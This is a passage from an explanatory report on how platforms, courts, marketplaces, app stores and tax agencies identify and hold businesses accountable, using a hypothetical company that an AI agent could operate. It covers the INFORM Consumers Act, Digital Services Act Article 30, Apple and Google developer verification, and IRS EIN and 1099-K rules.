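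If a platform suspends an account because it suspects that the account has changed hands, belongs to someone already banned or relies on forged documents, a well-written explanation won't settle the matter. The platform may ask for a new ID scan, a new selfie or a live video call with the person named on the account. Payment processors can make similar demands of the company's representative. A person who helped only at sign-up may therefore have to come back months later, at short notice, and answer questions about a business they have never run.

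No general federal law in the United States entitles a suspended business to reasons or a hearing, so its rights depend mostly on its contract with the platform. In the EU, the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 requires a marketplace or app store to give its reasons by the time a suspension takes effect, and normally to give 30 days' notice before it closes an account for good. All but the smallest platforms must also run a free complaints system and name at least two mediators they are willing to use.

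The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has some similar rules. If a platform suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms, the business has at least six months to complain. If the business is dissatisfied with the outcome, it can take the case to a certified out-of-court body, whose decision does not bind either side. The platform pays the body's fees if the business wins. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's decisions on complaints, so it can't decide them by automated means alone. The business can send its complaint electronically and doesn't need a human to write it.

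These rights would not help the example company much. Both laws protect only businesses based in the EU, not a Delaware company that sells to Europeans. The 2019 regulation also excludes online payment services, so even a European company could not use it to challenge a processor that closed its account. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of that regulation, largely because newer laws overlap with it.

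### When somebody sues

A lawsuit begins with *service*, the formal delivery of legal papers. For a Delaware company, the papers normally go to its registered agent. If the company has let that agent lapse, Delaware law allows the person suing to serve the secretary of state instead, so it can't avoid a suit by having nobody at its office. In federal court, the company then usually has 21 days to respond.

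The company needs a lawyer to write that response. The US Supreme Court observed in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993) that for nearly two centuries corporations had been able to appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer. A federal appeals court held in *Lattanzio* (2007) that this rule applies even to an LLC with only one owner. Most state courts have a similar rule. The owner of the example company therefore could not defend it in court without a lawyer, although she could defend herself.

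The lawyer must be human, but the owner may never have to appear in court. An AI agent could find a lawyer, send the documents and pay the bill. A careful lawyer would still want instructions from someone with authority to give them, because under professional rules a company is a client that acts through its officers, directors and other authorized people.

Small-claims courts relax the rule that a company needs a lawyer, but they still require a human. In California, lawyers generally can't appear in small claims. A corporation must send an employee, officer or director, and it can't hire someone solely for that purpose. Delaware's Justice of the Peace Court, which hears claims of up to $25,000, lets a company appear through an officer or employee who has filed the right form. Many platforms' contracts send disputes to private arbitration, which often has looser rules about who may represent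 a company.

Testimony is harder to delegate to software. Under the federal rules, the other side can require a company to choose someone to answer questions on its behalf under oath. That person need not have witnessed anything, but must learn the information the company has. An AI agent cannot take the oath, so if one ran the business, somebody would have to study its logs and swear to what they show. The logs can also be evidence, usually with a qualified person's certification of how the system produced them.

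A court can also order a particular individual to testify. Anyone who ignores this order, called a *subpoena*, risks being held in contempt of court and fined or jailed. The banks, card networks and platforms have no comparable power. US courts can subpoena American citizens and residents who are abroad, but generally not foreigners abroad, so a foreign owner of a Delaware company who lives abroad may not have to testify unless a court in their own country helps.

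If the company never responds, the person suing can ask for a *default judgment*. The court then generally treats the factual claims about who was at fault as true, though it may hold a hearing on how much the company owes. The same can happen if an AI agent files a response without a lawyer, because the court may strike out the response. The winner can collect from the company's bank account and can ask the court to order people to answer questions about where the rest of its money is. Courts sometimes reopen default judgments for a good reason, but most judges probably wouldn't accept that the company's software missed the letter.

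### A business that always pays

A company could try to avoid all this by having its software refund anyone who asks, accept every chargeback and settle every claim. If 2% of the example company's 1,000 monthly customers are unhappy, and they all ask for a refund instead of disputing the charge, it refunds 20 sales, $400 in total, and has no disputes.

If the same 20 customers go to their banks instead, the company loses $700, including a $15 fee for each chargeback. About eight of the disputes would be on Visa, enough to cross the lower threshold. Accepting the disputes doesn't lower the count, because the networks count them whatever the outcome. To avoid this, the company has to refund the customer before the complaint becomes a dispute. Visa's Rapid Dispute Resolution service does this automatically, under rules the merchant sets. Adyen notes that these refunds do not count as disputes.

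The policy has an obvious weakness, since customers may learn that the tool is free to anyone who complains. Refunds also count toward Mastercard's scam rule, so a new company's generosity could trigger the kind of investigation it was meant to avoid. Some demands also can't be met with money:

| Demand | Can paying end it? | Human needed to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund request | Yes | None |
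| Chargeback | Yes, though it still counts toward the networks' limits | None |
| Suspension over conduct or products | Rarely | Often none |
| Suspension over identity | No | The person named on the account |
| Lawsuit for money | Usually, by settling or by paying the judgment | A lawyer, and sometimes a witness |
| Subpoena for testimony | No | The person named, or someone the company chooses |

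A solvent company that sold a decent product and refunded quickly might go for years without a human answering a complaint. An investigator who wanted sworn answers would be a much greater risk to it than a customer seeking a $20 refund. If nobody gave those answers, a court could still fine the company and let creditors take the money in its accounts.

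## Proving who you are to an online marketplace

Anyone who wants to sue a company has to find it first. Customers who buy the example company's desk lamps on a marketplace may know it only by a shop name. Laws in the United States and the European Union therefore make marketplaces collect details about their sellers. The aim is *traceability*, meaning that a buyer or an authority can find out who a seller is and how to reach them.

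A seller can be traceable without being creditworthy, which an acquirer judges before it lets a merchant take cards. Suppose one of the lamps catches fire and does $3,000 of damage. If the company is traceable, the buyer can learn its name and address and sue it, but if it has only $200 in the bank, she may never collect more than that. Neither law requires a seller to have savings, insurance or a reserve.

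### The US law starts at 200 sales

The INFORM Consumers Act took effect on June 27, 2023. In *The INFORM Consumers Act as a Brand Protection Tool*, Settlemyer and Woo explain that Congress wanted to deter people from selling counterfeit and stolen goods anonymously. Both are attorneys at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the Act alongside the states.

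The Act covers only "high-volume" sellers. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Collection, Verification, and Disclosure of Information by Online Marketplaces to Inform Consumers*, defines these as sellers with at least 200 sales and at least $5,000 in revenue within any 12 months of the past two years. A dealer who sells 150 new watches a year at $1,000 each is not covered, because 150 sales are too few. Each marketplace counts only the sales for which it handled the payment.

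Used goods don't count. Software doesn't either, because a "consumer product" must be tangible, according to the FTC. The example company could therefore sell any number of its $20 tools without becoming a high-volume seller.

A seller that qualifies has 10 days to give the marketplace:

- a bank account number, or the name of the person or firm to be paid if there is no account
- a tax number
- a working email address and phone number
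- a name, if the seller is an individual, or an official document, if it is a company

A company can give the marketplace either a copy of a government ID for an individual who acts on its behalf, or a government record or tax document that shows the company's name and physical address. The Act therefore doesn't require a company to show the marketplace anyone's ID. The letter in which the IRS assigns a tax number might be enough, if it gives a physical address. The IRS will have asked for a human responsible party before issuing that number, but the marketplace doesn't have to know who that person is.

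The marketplace then has 10 days to verify what it has received. The Act lets it choose its methods, but they must let it "reliably determine" that the information is valid, belongs to the seller or someone acting for the seller, and is neither stolen nor forged. The marketplace may also presume that the information in a valid government tax document was correct on the day the government issued it.

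At least once a year, the marketplace must remind the seller to keep its details current. The seller then has 10 days to certify electronically that nothing has changed or that it has reported any changes. This is a much weaker requirement than a signature under penalty of perjury. The Act doesn't require an individual to make the statement, and it doesn't appear to set a fine for a seller who makes a false one. An AI agent with access to the account could submit the certification.

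A seller that ignores one of these demands gets a notice and another 10 days to comply. If it still doesn't, the marketplace must suspend the seller's sales until it does.

Buyers learn who a seller is only if the seller earns at least $20,000 a year on that marketplace. The marketplace must show them the seller's name, physical address and a way to get in touch, either on the product page or in the order confirmation and purchase history. The name can be the company's, and the contact method can be the marketplace's own messaging system. Sellers who work from home can ask the marketplace to show only their country and state. They lose that privacy if they lied to get it or don't answer customers' questions within a reasonable time. The marketplace must suspend them if they then refuse to let it publish the full details.

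### The EU law starts before the first sale

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes marketplaces collect a trader's details before the trader can offer anything to consumers in the EU. A trader is anyone who sells products or services in the course of business, wherever they are based. The article has applied since February 17, 2024, and marketplaces had 12 months from that date to get the same details from existing traders, according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

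The text published by the Council of the EU requires the trader's name, address, phone number, email address and payment account details. It also requires a copy of the trader's identification document, or an electronic ID, and the trader's number in a public business register if it has one. The trader must also certify that it will offer only products or services that comply with EU law, but this *self-certification* does not help prove who the trader is.

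It is less clear whose identification document a company should supply, since a company has no passport. The article requires each item only "where applicable to the trader", so a marketplace might conclude that it needs the passport of the company's representative, or it might accept a certificate from a business register. The law's preamble mentions both kinds of document as useful evidence.

The marketplace must make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable and complete. It can search free official databases, such as national business registers and the EU's system for checking tax numbers, or ask for supporting documents. Under the preamble, marketplaces need not carry out excessive or costly investigations and do not guarantee the information to buyers. The trader is liable for the accuracy of its details.

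These databases work best for European companies. A Delaware company with no European registration would generally not appear in them, so the marketplace would have to rely on the documents the company sent.

There is no yearly certification. If the marketplace has reason to think a detail is wrong or out of date, it must ask the trader to correct it, and it must quickly suspend a trader who doesn't.

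Sellers may also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. In its help page *Trader Status*, Envato, a marketplace for digital designs, tells sellers that they are responsible for determining whether they are traders and that it cannot do this for them. A business that wrongly answered "no" could avoid the checks, at least until someone noticed the error.

Marketplaces are exempt if they have fewer than 50 employees and their yearly turnover or balance sheet is no more than €10 million. A marketplace that outgrows these limits gets 12 months to comply. The exemption never applies to platforms the European Commission has designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

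| | INFORM Consumers Act | Article 30 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | New or unused physical goods | Products and services |
| When the check begins | After 200 sales and $5,000 in 12 months | Before the first offer to EU consumers |
| Papers from a company | An individual's ID or an official business document | An identification document or electronic ID, "where applicable" |
| How well the marketplace must check | By methods that can "reliably determine" that the details are genuine | By its "best efforts" |
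| When the seller must confirm its details again | At least once a year | When the marketplace has reason to doubt them |
| What buyers see | Name, address and a means of contact, from $20,000 a year | Name, address, phone, email, any register number and the self-certification, from the start |
| Small marketplaces | Covered | Mostly exempt |

### The example company under both laws

Suppose the company lists its lamps at $40 each on January 1, 2027. It sells 50 a month to Americans and offers them to Germans from the same day.

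For the German offer, the marketplace must have all the company's details before January 1 and show most of them to buyers at once. Article 30 has no exception for people who work from home. If the owner has given her home as the company's address, German customers will be able to see it.

In the United States the company reaches $5,000 in mid-March, after 125 sales, but it becomes a high-volume seller only on April 30, with its 200th sale and $8,000 in revenue. It must hand over its details by May 10, and if it waits until then, the marketplace must verify them by May 20. On October 31, the company's 500th sale takes it to $20,000, and American buyers gain the right to see its name and contact details. The first yearly reminder is due by about May 2028. If the owner ignored it, the company would have 10 days to certify and at least another 10 after a warning before its sales stopped.

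The Act therefore lets the company trade for four months before anyone has to check who it is, which may be much longer than a fraudulent shop needs. But large marketplaces usually ask for identification before the first sale, so the delay probably matters most on smaller sites.

### What regulators have punished

In 2025 the FTC brought its first case under the INFORM Act, against Whaleco, which operates the marketplace Temu. The FTC alleged that Temu gave shoppers no way to report suspicious activity by phone and left sellers' details off its mobile site and the product listings inside its shopping games. The missing details included full names and physical addresses, according to Reed Smith's *FTC enforcement action against Temu underscores importance of INFORM Consumers Act*.

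Temu settled for $2 million. The maximum penalty was $50,120 per violation when the Act took effect, so the settlement equals the maximum for about 40 violations, a small number for a marketplace with many high-volume sellers. The case was also about what Temu told shoppers, and the FTC did not accuse it of accepting sellers with false papers.

The EU's fines have been far larger, but they were not for breaches of Article 30 either. In May 2026 the European Commission fined Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk that its sellers were offering illegal products. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), an independent organization found that a very high percentage of the chargers it bought on Temu failed basic safety tests. The organization did not test whether the sellers' names and addresses were real.

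In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce similar risks. It found that AliExpress had enforced its penalties so poorly that shops selling illegal products stayed open, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026).

On November 17, 2026, the Commission reached its most relevant finding for traceability, a preliminary view that Temu had also failed to take effective measures against illegal products. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Commission criticized Temu, among other things, for penalizing individual shops instead of the traders behind them. A trader with four shops can lose one and keep selling through the other three. Temu can still contest the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A few weeks earlier, the Commission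 had accepted Temu's plan to correct earlier failings, according to *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny* (Soares, 2026).

The Commission has asked the fashion marketplace Shein about the traceability of its traders, according to the European Parliament's *Aliexpress, Temu, Shein in the Spotlight*. But Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, does not list traceability among the subjects of the formal case against Shein. National authorities also enforce Article 30. In Ireland, the consumer regulator does this, as CCPC's *The Digital Services Act* explains.

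Very large platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit, which covers Article 30 and many other duties. But no regulator seems to have published a test of how many sellers' details are false, so it is hard to tell how well either law works.

### What marketplaces add by contract

Large marketplaces often ask for more than the law requires. Amazon, for example, asks new sellers for a government ID and may also ask for a recent bank or card statement. It may ask the person to take a selfie or join a video call, and it sometimes mails a code to the business address for the seller to enter online. Entering the code shows only that somebody at that address can read the mail. The video call is much harder to pass without a human, though it normally happens once unless something later raises suspicion.

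These checks are company practice, but regulators can sometimes make them binding. In June 2025 AliExpress promised to verify its sellers more robustly, including with stronger identity checks "through relevant technological means". According to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025), the commitments last five years, and breaking one would automatically breach the Act. Jahangir reports that the Commission later found the commitments lacked specific, measurable targets. That could make it difficult to prove that AliExpress had broken its promise on seller verification.

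### Do these laws check documents or people?

Sellers prove who they are to an online marketplace mostly with documents. The INFORM Act lets a company identify itself without any individual's ID, and a copy of an ID satisfies Article 30. Neither law requires the marketplace to compare a face with a photograph or to find out who runs the shop from day to day. If an AI agent ran a company with genuine papers, these checks probably wouldn't reveal it.

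The strongest evidence on the other side is the INFORM Act's definition of verification, which requires a marketplace to be able to tell that an ID is not "misappropriated". A scan of a stolen passport can look perfect, so the marketplace may need a selfie or a video call. But the definition also allows documents that belong to an individual acting on the seller's behalf, and it doesn't require that individual to control the business.

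This is enough for many disputes. A customer burned by a lamp wants a company to sue and an address for the legal papers, and doesn't much care who designed the lamp. An investigator who needs to find a person can start with the bank account number, because a US bank should have identified at least one person who controls the company. The marketplace in effect relies on the bank's check, which is less useful if the account is in a country with weaker rules.

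Document checks are much less useful against people who come back after a ban, because a new company has new, genuine papers. Jahangir reports that the EU's advisory board of national regulators has identified sellers who return under new identities as a persistent problem. The card industry deals with this by listing a terminated merchant's owners for five years, but neither marketplace law creates a shared list of banned sellers.

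Both laws also limit what marketplaces can do with the information. Under the INFORM Act, they may not use data collected solely to comply with the Act for any other purpose unless another law requires it. Article 30 requires them to delete a trader's details six months after the relationship ends. If a banned owner returns with a new company after that, the marketplace may have no earlier details to compare with the new company's papers, unless it kept a record for some other lawful reason.

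## Proving who you are to an app store

The INFORM Act doesn't cover software, so no American marketplace law requires anyone to check who sells the example company's $20 tool, but Apple and Google check anyway. Developers have to accept the two companies' contracts to get into their app stores. An ordinary marketplace can only take down a banned seller's listings, but Apple and Google can also block the seller's app when it comes from outside their stores, because they control the software that decides which apps a phone will install.

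Apple already uses that power. Developers can put an app on their own iPhone without enrolling with Apple, but they must enroll to distribute it to others. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that in one month Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps from outside its store and the alternative stores it approves. Until this year, Google required identity checks only for its own store, Google Play. It is now extending them to apps from any source on nearly all Android phones outside China.

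### Enrolling with Apple

Apple's *Program enrollment* describes two kinds of account. An individual enrolls under their legal name, which the App Store shows as the seller. An organization must be a legal entity, and the store shows the organization's name. Apple tells sole proprietors and "single-person" businesses to enroll as individuals. The example company has only one person, but it is an LLC, which is a legal entity, so it can probably enroll as an organization and keep its owner's name off the store.

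Apple requires an organization to have a working website, an email address at its own domain and a D-U-N-S Number (a nine-digit company identifier from the data firm Dun & Bradstreet). The organization also needs a person with authority to bind it to contracts, who can be the owner, an executive, a senior project lead or an employee whom a senior colleague has authorized. Anyone other than the owner or founder must give Apple a reference who can confirm their authority. Delaware's proposed AIC might have trouble qualifying, because the human who represents its parent company doesn't clearly fit any of these descriptions.

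Individuals give their legal name, phone number and address, and Apple sometimes asks for a government ID number or a picture of a photo ID. For organizations, Apple's *Identity verification* mentions the D-U-N-S Number, the check on authority and possibly notarized business documents. It doesn't mention a photo ID, but Apple doesn't say the list is complete.

The process can be slow. In *Organization enrollment stuck 5+ weeks at "authority to bind" verification*, a 2026 post on Apple's developer forum, a company reports waiting more than five weeks for Apple to confirm its founder's authority to bind the company. Forums attract people with problems, so this wait was probably not typical.

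Membership costs $99 a year. To renew, the developer pays again, and Apple's instructions don't include a new identity check, so software could handle the renewal. If the payment fails, the company can suddenly lose its sales. One developer wrote in *Renew button not showing anywhere* that Apple removed their apps after an automatic renewal failed in April 2026, and that they could find no way to pay. According to *Program Renewal*, an older Apple page, free apps return within 24 hours of a late renewal, and paid apps return once the developer completes the contract for them.

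### The accounts Apple closes

In 2025 Apple rejected more than 138,000 enrollments and admitted over 306,000 new developers. It also closed 193,035 existing accounts, all but 333 of them for fraud, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It had closed 428,000 accounts in 2022, 118,000 in 2023 and 146,000 in 2024.

Pixel Envy's *Apple Gets Its Annual Fraud Prevention Headlines* argues that Apple publishes these figures every year to persuade developers and regulators that iPhone apps should come only through its store. But the figures also show the limits of checking people at sign-up. Apple closed about 63 accounts for every 100 developers it admitted, and the owners of those accounts had already passed enrollment, though some of the accounts may have been old ones that faced weaker checks.

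Apple reviews apps as well as developers, and that check has a similar weakness. In 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps whose developers had submitted something harmless, such as a calculator, and then changed it after it passed review to commit fraud.

Some of the closures may be mistakes. In mobilegamer.biz's *App Store fraud crackdown wrongly nukes accounts and withholds millions from devs*, Phillip Shoemaker, who ran Apple's app review until 2016, says Apple has accused innocent developers of fraud, shown them no evidence and kept their earnings. He relies on what the developers told him. Apple received 10,127 appeals in 2025 and restored 499 accounts, about one for every 20 appeals. That low rate could mean either that Apple is usually right or that its appeals are hard to win.

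Developers in the EU can also complain under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, but few do. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* counts 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, including those about restricted apps as well as closed accounts.

### Google Play asks for a photo ID

Google has verified the developers on its store since 2023. An individual uploads a government photo ID and proof of address, and the check takes about three business days, according to Google's *Verify your identity*. An organization needs a D-U-N-S Number, its registration papers and the photo ID of someone with legal authority to represent it, such as a director. Google accepts that person's ID from any country.

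Google requires an individual's ID even from a company, which the INFORM Act does not. Its store also shows customers more than many small sellers would like, including a developer's verified legal name and address. According to Google's *Verifying your Play Console developer account for organizations*, an organization's phone number and email address are public too.

### Extending the check to the whole phone

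In August 2025 Google announced that it would also verify developers who distribute apps outside its store. Installing such apps is called *sideloading*. The rule covers *certified* devices, which come with Google's services. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, says these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

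The system works like this:

1. The developer opens an account, pays $25 and proves their identity. An organization again needs a representative's photo ID, according to Google's *Android Developer Verification*.
2. The developer registers each app's *package name*, which identifies the app, and its *signing key*, the cryptographic key that shows that updates come from the same source.
3. When somebody installs an app, a Google service on the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered it.
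4. If nobody has, the phone blocks the normal installation.

Google doesn't examine the app itself as part of this identity check. *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) compares the process to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening.

A human is needed mainly at the start, to provide ID for the developer account. Google has built tools that let a developer's software register apps automatically, so an AI agent with access to a verified account could register new apps without asking anyone for ID again.

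The rule took effect as planned on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but it was narrower than first announced. Frey had written that it would cover any app installed on a certified device in those countries. By June, *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) had limited the first phase to seven stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. The rule still doesn't cover apps downloaded from a website or a smaller store.

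The global rollout begins in January 2027 with the same seven stores and will spread to every install source over several months, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of installations, so most users may notice nothing. But the most contentious part of the plan has not started, and Google does not appear to have published any results on malware from the first four countries.

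### The exceptions

Students and hobbyists can open a free account with an email address and no government ID. Google launched these accounts in August 2026 with a limit of 20 devices and has since raised it to 50.

Experienced users can still install unregistered apps through Google's *advanced flow*. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, lists the steps. The user finds a setting in the phone's developer options, unlocks the phone again, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts it and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. Google's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the restart cuts off a scammer who is on a call with the user or controlling the phone remotely, and that the wait gives the victim time to think. A user has to do this only once, and the choice carries over to a new phone.

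The wait does not apply to apps installed from a computer with Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool. Google also exempts apps that employers distribute through their own stores to phones they manage, and it does not run the checks in sanctioned countries.

None of this helps the example company much, because it has far more than 50 customers and few people would wait a day to install a $20 tool. Once the rule applies to direct downloads, the company's owner will have to send Google an ID to sell an Android app from its own website.

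### Would a real name stop a scammer?

Google argues that malware is concentrated outside its store, that the same people keep spreading it, and that they would find this much harder if they had to use their real names.

The evidence on malware is thin. Frey reported over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, and seven months later Forsythe put the figure at over 90 times. Neither explained how Google had counted, and Forsythe didn't explain why the ratio had nearly doubled. Google also reviews the apps on its store, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to checking developers' identities.

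Scammers could plausibly return after Google blocks an app, since one who works anonymously loses only that app and can release another. Frey wrote that repeat offenders were often behind the scams in the first four countries, but gave no numbers.

The claim about real names is the hardest to assess. Frey cites Google's experience on its own store since 2023 but again gives no figures. Apple's closures suggest that plenty of fraud gets past identity checks, though there might be far more without them.

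How well an identity check deters scammers depends largely on what another verified account costs. Suppose a fake banking app earns a scammer $5,000 before Google blocks it. If the scammer then pays someone $300 to use their identity, plus the $25 fee, a second app that earns the same still makes a profit of $4,675. In this invented example, the check would deter the scammer only if Google blocked the app much sooner or if people willing to lend their names became scarce and expensive.

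The owner of a verified account can also sell it or lend it to someone else. Suppose a student verifies an account with her passport and sells it to a stranger, who uses it to spread malware. Google can ban the account and give the police her name, but the stranger loses only what he paid her. The threat of a ban falls mainly on the student, who may not have understood the risk. In some regions, Apple requires an identity check when one person formally transfers an account to another, but that doesn't help if the student stays the official holder and lets someone else use the account. Neither company appears to publish how many of the accounts it closes were sold or lent.

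The check probably stops some people who would otherwise have started again the same afternoon, and it gives investigators someone to question. It seems much less likely to stop an organized group that can pay to use other people's identities.

### The case against Google's rule

The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers will have to pay Google, accept its terms, hand over government ID and list all their apps. The advanced flow and ADB remain, so the campaign's home page is wrong to say the rule will apply to every app and device with "no opt-out". Its case about Google's control is stronger. Even a hobbyist who doesn't need an ID must register with Google before friends can install an app in the normal way. Google could also change the exceptions, for example by lowering the 50-device limit, which it has raised before.

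The rule could also make Google's mistakes more harmful to developers. If Google wrongly bans a developer from its store today, the developer can offer the app elsewhere. Once the rule covers every source of apps, losing verified status would cut the developer off from nearly all ordinary Android users outside China.

Privacy matters most to developers with something to fear. Someone who makes a messaging app for dissidents may not want to give a copy of their passport to a company that governments can pressure. Google replies that it uses the information only to verify developers and register their apps, and that anyone who wants to stay unverified can use a limited account or the advanced flow. But the limited account's 50 devices are too few for a protest movement, and many of the movement's members would probably give up during the advanced flow's 24-hour wait.

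F-Droid has called the rule an "existential threat", according to Keep Android Open. Many of its apps come from volunteers who may not want to register, and F-Droid builds and signs many of them itself, so it is less clear who should register those. Google has published a guide for such apps. F-Droid is still investing in its store, and in September it announced a complete rewrite of its app, as Mehta (2026) reports in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*.

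Many Android enthusiasts dislike the advanced flow too. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) cites a reader poll in which 82% called it overkill or said it made Android less open. Readers of an Android news site aren't typical users, and the people most at risk from phone scams probably didn't vote.

Still, the 24-hour wait may be the best-designed part of the plan. It disrupts a scam that depends on hurrying the victim, and it would do so even if Google collected no IDs. Google could have imposed the wait on all sideloaded apps and left developers anonymous, but honest developers would have lost customers. In effect, the ID check lets those developers spare their customers the wait by identifying themselves.

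### Selling the same tool on the web

The company could avoid both stores by turning its tool into a website. Neither Apple nor Google checks who made a website before a phone opens it.

| How the customer gets the tool | Who checks the developer | Photo ID | Developer fee | Does the check cover the app's content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | Apple | Sometimes | $99 a year | Yes |
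| Google Play | Google | Yes | $25 | Yes |
| Android app from the company's own site, under the full rule | Google | Yes | $25 | No |
| Website in a browser | Nobody | No | None | No |

Selling through a website would make the company much less visible, since the App Store alone has more than 850 million visitors a week. The website also couldn't use every feature of a phone. The company would still need a payment processor, which would ask for the owner's identity before she could take cards. But if Apple closed her developer account, she could keep selling to iPhone owners through the browser as long as the processor kept her as a customer.

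## Tax numbers and income reports

The example company could avoid Apple's and Google's checks by selling only through its own website, but it would still have to deal with tax agencies, which use two checks. A *tax number* ties the business to a named person at the start. *Third-party reports*, which payment firms and marketplaces file after the year ends, let tax agencies compare what the business received with what it declared.

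### Applying for a US number

By default, the IRS taxes a one-owner LLC's income as the owner's own, but the company still needs an employer identification number (EIN) to open most business bank accounts.

The application must name the company's responsible party. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025), that person must be able to direct what happens to the company's money, not just have a right to receive it. A child who will benefit from an entity's property but has no authority to manage it does not qualify, according to the IRS. An owner who leaves every daily decision to an AI agent probably still qualifies, as long as she can overrule it and move the funds.

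The IRS bars nominees because they hide who owns a business, which makes it easier to conceal income, according to the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*. A founder may use a nominee to file the state papers, but must identify the real responsible party before applying for the tax number.

A founder in the United States who has a Social Security number or individual taxpayer number can apply online and get an EIN immediately. A foreign founder who has neither number, and isn't eligible for one, writes "foreign" or "N/A" in the box for that number and can't apply online. The instructions let applicants with no US home or office apply by phone. But the IRS's *IRM Procedural Update* (2026), a change to its staff manual, tells employees to treat any company formed in the United States as domestic and to direct callers from those companies to another way of applying. A foreign owner of a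 Delaware LLC therefore has to apply by fax, which takes about four business days, or by mail, which takes about four weeks.

### What the IRS checks before it issues a number

The IRS checks the name and number on the application against its records more closely than it checks who is applying. The online system refuses an application if the responsible party has a recorded date of death, according to another IRS manual update. But *Further Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen the Controls* (2025), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes (TIGTA), reports that the system operates at the lowest of three federal levels of identity assurance, which has "no requirement to link the applicant to a specific real-life identity". The next level would require evidence that the claimed identity exists in the real world.

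The IRS issued more than 8.2 million EINs in the 2024 fiscal year, 87% of them online. The auditors found several kinds of error in earlier years:

- Applicants used nine Social Security numbers to apply for 10,271 EINs between 2018 and 2023.
- More than 126,000 EINs issued between June 2019 and December 2023 had another business as the responsible party, which the rules forbid. In the sample the IRS reviewed, its own employees had created or updated the records.
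- The IRS issued 1,545 EINs to taxpayers whose deaths were already in its files.

The IRS limits each responsible party to one EIN a day, but this rule might not have stopped the people behind the nine Social Security numbers. They obtained an average of about 1,140 EINs per number over six years, or roughly one every two days for each. The IRS has since blocked those nine numbers. It also agreed to raise the online system to the next identity level only if its own yearly evaluation supports the change.

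Foreign founders take a slower route but may face a lighter check. If the responsible party has no US number, the IRS has no record of its own to compare with the name, and it does not ask for a passport in the form's instructions.

The IRS also depends on companies to report a new responsible party within the 60-day limit. In *Businesses, charities, others with Employer Identification Numbers must update responsible party information* (2021), the IRS acknowledged that its records of responsible parties were "often outdated or incorrect" and said it would send letters to about 100,000 businesses. A person could therefore remain a company's official contact long after leaving it.

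### What payment firms report

Payment firms report a seller's yearly receipts to the IRS on Form 1099-K. The IRS's *Form 1099-K FAQs* (2025) set out two rules. Payment apps and online marketplaces must report a seller who receives more than $20,000 *and* makes more than 200 sales in a year, though some states set lower limits. Card processors must report payments of any amount. The income is taxable whether or not anyone reports it.

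A 2021 law would have lowered the limit for apps and marketplaces to $600, with no minimum number of sales. The IRS repeatedly delayed the change, and Congress restored the old limit in July 2025. Under the $600 rule, the marketplace would have had to report the example company's sales after it sold 16 lamps at $40 each.

The US government will see nearly all of the company's income. The company sells 12,000 copies of its $20 tool a year through its own website, and its payment processor reports the full $240,000. It also sells 600 lamps a year to Americans on a marketplace, for $24,000. The marketplace has to report the whole year's sales once they pass both 200 lamps and $20,000. They pass 200 lamps in May and $20,000 in November, with the 501st lamp. If the company sold 40 lamps a month instead of 50, its $19,200 in sales would stay below the federal limit.

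The reports show gross payments, before refunds and fees. If the company refunds 2% of its $240,000 in software sales, the report still shows $240,000, although the company keeps only $235,200 before fees. A report may therefore differ from a tax return for an innocent reason.

### Sellers who give no number

A seller opening an account that will generate these reports must certify, under penalty of perjury, that its tax number is correct. If the number is missing or wrong, the payer may have to hold back 24% of each payment and send it to the IRS, according to the IRS's *Backup withholding*.

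For marketplaces and payment apps, withholding starts only once the seller passes both limits. In an example from the IRS's *Backup Withholding on Third Party Network Transactions* (2026), a seller with no tax number receives 201 payments totaling $20,000.01, and the platform withholds from the entire 201st payment. The next year, it withholds from every payment, even if the total stays below the limits. A calendar year with no payments resets the rule. KPMG's *Final regulations* (2026) reports that these rules became final in August 2026, unchanged from the proposal.

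If the example company gave its marketplace no tax number, it would lose nothing on its first 500 lamps. The marketplace would hold back 24% of the $4,000 from the last 100 lamps, or $960. The next year it would hold back $5,760 from the same $24,000 in sales. The company would lose money on every lamp if its profit margin was below 24%, because the withholding applies to the price, not the profit. The owner could recover the money only by claiming it on a tax return, which would identify her.

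The company probably wouldn't get that far, because the INFORM Act would make the marketplace suspend its sales soon after the 200th lamp. Withholding matters more for sellers of used goods and software, which that Act does not cover.

The IRS also tells payers when a name and number do not match. After the first notice, the seller can stop the withholding by sending a signed form. If the seller appears on the IRS's list again within three years, it must provide a copy of a Social Security card, or an IRS letter confirming that the company's name and EIN match, according to the IRS's *Backup withholding “B” program*. The letter does not confirm who runs the company, so a company with a genuine EIN can get one even if the responsible party has nothing to do with the business.

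### The European reports

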